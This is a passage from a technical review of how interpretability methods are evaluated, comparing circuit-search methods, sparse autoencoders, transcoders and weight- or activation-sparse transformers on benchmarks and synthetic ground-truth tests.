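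ACDC and EAP-IG performed best on the 16 models in the main evaluation, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC ablates connections one at a time, while EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from averaged gradients. ACDC clearly beat a third method, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from that method about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons on circuits worked out by hand had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and the third method.

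Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient, did poorly, but this may be due more to the models than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. They describe the collection as a worst case, so that a method that fails on it won't work on larger models either. The small gradients weaken that inference, because they could cause a method to fail on these models and may not occur in larger ones.

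### Faithful circuits and true circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared search methods both on a model with a built-in name-completion circuit and on ordinary models. For the ordinary models they could only measure faithfulness. They had each method propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculated:

distance = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

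Here, f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections. A distance of 0 is best. Some of their results for name completion were as follows:

| Search method | Built-in circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with values from a second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
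| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with the least harmful constants | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The two measures often rank the methods differently, though EAP-IG did well on both. Patching each connection separately gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small, but it ranked the connections of the built-in circuit worse than random scores did. Information flow routes look for similarity between what one component writes and what another reads, without any intervention. They found the built-in circuit about as well as EAP did but gave much less faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small.

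The choice of replacement values shows one reason for this. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing activations with values from a second prompt. As they expected, EAP did far better in GPT-2 Small when it searched with the same kind of value, since the search then resembles the test. On the built-in circuit, where the answer doesn't depend on how faithfulness is measured, searching with averages did slightly better. This shows that a large advantage in faithfulness may not carry over to finding the right connections. The gap between 0.73 and 0.78 is small and comes from only one model, so it doesn't establish that averages are the better choice.

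The low score for separate patching is also uncertain. Mueller and colleagues ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that testing connections one at a time can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing several together.

The distance measure also gives small circuits very little weight, because it averages evenly over all proportions of connections. A method whose circuits did nothing until they contained 2% of the connections, and matched the model perfectly after that, would still score only 0.02. In GPT-2 Small, researchers usually want a circuit with fewer than 2% of the connections.

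Mueller and colleagues keep a public leaderboard, and a later competition used the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved circuit search by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effect on the behaviour was unstable.

### SAE features against neurons and trained directions

The benchmark also tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a method has found the carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such predictions that are correct.

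Mueller and colleagues compared directions that DAS trained for each variable, features from publicly released SAEs, and the individual entries of the activation, which they call neurons. For SAE features and neurons, they trained a mask to choose which to copy. The table gives the average over layers for two variables, the carried digit and the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions.

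| What the researcher copies | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried digit, Gemma 2 2B | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions (DAS) | 76% | 74% | 31% | 54% |
| Neurons | 63% | 69% | 33% | 47% |
| SAE features | 54% | 55% | 32% | 38% |

The SAE features were no better than neurons on any of these, and usually worse. This agrees with the results in GPT-2 Small, where edits with general SAEs were much less precise than edits with a supervised dictionary. However, "neuron" here mostly means an entry of the residual stream, so we can conclude little from this about the inner neurons of MLP layers.

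The success of DAS is less informative because its training maximises the same score that the benchmark reports, though on different prompts. DAS can also find directions that change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. The competition's entrants raised the scores further with nonlinear methods, which are even more flexible in fitting a proposed variable.

We also don't know that the variables are there. Nobody built a carry step into Gemma, so all three methods could have scored low because they missed one that exists or because the model adds in some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do with 36 + 59. Because this half of the benchmark tests hypotheses about ordinary models, a method can score badly when the hypothesis is wrong.

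### Generating activations from known features

Researchers can test an SAE against a known answer by constructing artificial activations from feature directions they choose, then checking whether the SAE recovers those directions. A direction usually counts as recovered if at least one SAE feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more with it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment of this type from a paper on a training method called Group Bias Adaptation. The experiment used 128 true features, and the number active varied between inputs. A TopK SAE, which keeps the K largest activations, recovered 98.4% of the features when K was 20 but only 23.4% when K was 50. Group Bias Adaptation, which sets targets for how often features should be active, recovered all of them when its targets covered the right range of frequencies and 3.9% when they did not.

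SAEs are usually judged by how well they reconstruct activations. A larger K makes this easier, so an SAE can score better while its features get worse. If K lets it use 50 directions to rebuild an activation that contains 20 features, it can do so in many ways without learning the true features. Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so nobody can set K to match that number.

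*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found the same pattern in a toy network that represents features in eight dimensions. There are 32 features, each active 5% of the time, and the network learns to keep 22 of them. As the K of a TopK SAE rose from 4 to 13, its reconstruction loss fell by a factor of more than 30, but the share of the 22 features it recovered fell from 100% to 11%.

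Bal mainly wanted to know whether the recovered features do anything. For each true feature, he took the SAE feature with the closest direction, presented inputs on which only the true feature was active, and checked whether the SAE feature was active too. Then he ablated the SAE feature and measured the effect on the network's output. With K at 4, the SAE had recovered all 22 directions, but two of the matching features were never active when they should have been. Ablating those two had no effect on the output, even though their cosine similarities to the true features were above 0.999.

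This happens because the network stores some features in opposite directions. Suppose feature A writes (1, 0) and feature B writes (−1, 0), and the SAE learns one feature with the direction (1, 0). When A is active at 0.8, the SAE feature is also active at 0.8. When B is active at 0.8, the encoder computes −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0. The recovery test ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts both A and B as recovered. A researcher watching the SAE feature would never see B, but could still use the feature to steer the network, because setting it to −0.8 by hand would write B into the activation. Bal found five pairs that behaved this way.

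Like absorption, this can make a feature the model uses look absent from a circuit, but it doesn't require one feature to be a special case of the other.

The size of the problem is uncertain. Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of the features that passed the cosine test in a poor SAE were inert. That figure is 17 of the 22 matched pairs, and he identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the test. In a rerun under stricter conditions, three of the 18 recovered features were inert. The rerun's recovery rate of 82% (18 of 22) also conflicts with the earlier figure of 11% for K = 13. Bal attributes the changed counts to training that converged to different weights, but the change is too large for us to rely on any percentage from this SAE. He also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 Small and found that one of seven recovered concepts was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.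 The example with opposite directions is the stronger result, because it follows from the arithmetic of the encoder and can occur even in a good SAE.

### A circuit small enough to read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers to try to make circuits simple enough for a researcher to understand completely, although the circuits aren't known in advance. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

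One of their 20 tasks is to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token's embedding. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as a key. The final token always forms the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark.
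3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the final token. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

This account does not rely on any larger component whose workings remain unexplained, unlike the account of the name-completion circuit, which treats whole attention heads as single units. The parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could also check what else they do.

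Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same loss on their training data. Counting individual neurons and channels in both, they found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. This shows that sparse training makes circuits easier to find in the model's own units. It doesn't show that dense models lack simple mechanisms, because a dense model might have a compact circuit in terms of other directions.

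The circuits passed mean-ablation tests in both directions, but the team adjusted the scale and offset of each pruned circuit's logits before scoring it, and says it is unclear whether this is principled. It also says the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. A test that resampled the supposedly irrelevant nodes was already much harder to pass than mean ablation, and causal scrubbing also requires values with the same stated meaning to be interchangeable. The team tested something close to this by allowing each node only two values. Only some circuits still worked, partly because some nodes carry information in how active they are.

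Better evidence for one of these circuits is that it predicted the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a sparse model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. Two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly treat the list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did fail on long lists in this way, as did dense models of similar ability.

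### Twelve neurons, and what remains without them

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit activations instead of weights in a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token may contribute. Descriptions of these neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers treat these neurons as a reference answer for the units of computation, but they don't know in advance which of them form a circuit.

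For each of 16 prompts, the team added neurons to a circuit until the circuit alone gave the expected word at least 95% of its normal probability. It then set only the circuit's neurons to zero. Fifteen of the circuits reached the target within 50 neurons, with a median of 12.

| Prompt and expected word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability kept by the circuit alone | Probability kept without the circuit |
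|---|---|---|---|
| He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner **table** | 19 | 96% | 1% |
| Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to **eat** | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| The pirate looked at the map to find the hidden **treasure** | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| She brushed her hair and looked in the **mirror** | 3 | 96% | 91% |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but the model barely depends on them. Ablating a larger circuit of 20 neurons, which includes those three, still left 62.5% of the probability, so the model must have several ways to predict the word. A search that tests only faithfulness would miss the other ways, even in a model designed to be easy to interpret. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain what the attention heads contribute.

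Because the neurons' directions are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also compare SAEs with transcoders. They set both methods to use the correct number of features and the correct number of active features. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. The transcoder has nearly the same form as this model's MLP layers, which might explain its advantage, but it still scored higher when the team changed how it selected active features. The SAE's result is discouraging because every activation it received was a sum of eight directions from a fixed list, as SAEs assume.

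### From test models to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues' models are small and each does a single task, whereas GPT-2 Small uses the same heads for many tasks. Their training also removes the features that make ordinary circuits hard to study. It penalises components outside the circuit for affecting the answer, and it requires a change to the circuit to have its full predicted effect. A backup head that restored the answer would violate the second requirement, so good scores on these models don't show whether a method can handle self-repair.

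The models with sparse weights or activations avoid this problem because nobody prescribes their circuits, and the "mirror" example shows that redundancy appears anyway. But their training encourages them to keep different concepts in different neurons. To see what happens without that pressure, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones, and each original neuron was spread over about 20 dense ones. If ordinary models compress features in a similar way, a circuit of 12 sparse neurons could involve many more dense neurons, most of them shared with unrelated circuits. The experiment shows that compression can mix and spread features like this, but not that ordinary training does so.

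To connect the two kinds of model directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps and a sparsity step translating between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These are early results from a four-layer model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so the team doesn't expect to interpret the largest models in full this way.

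The mistake on long lists is more encouraging, because the team predicted it from a sparse circuit and then found it in dense models whose circuits they had not analyzed. Other mechanisms could also fail on long lists, so this doesn't prove that the dense models count brackets by averaging, but it gives researchers a specific mechanism to test for by patching.
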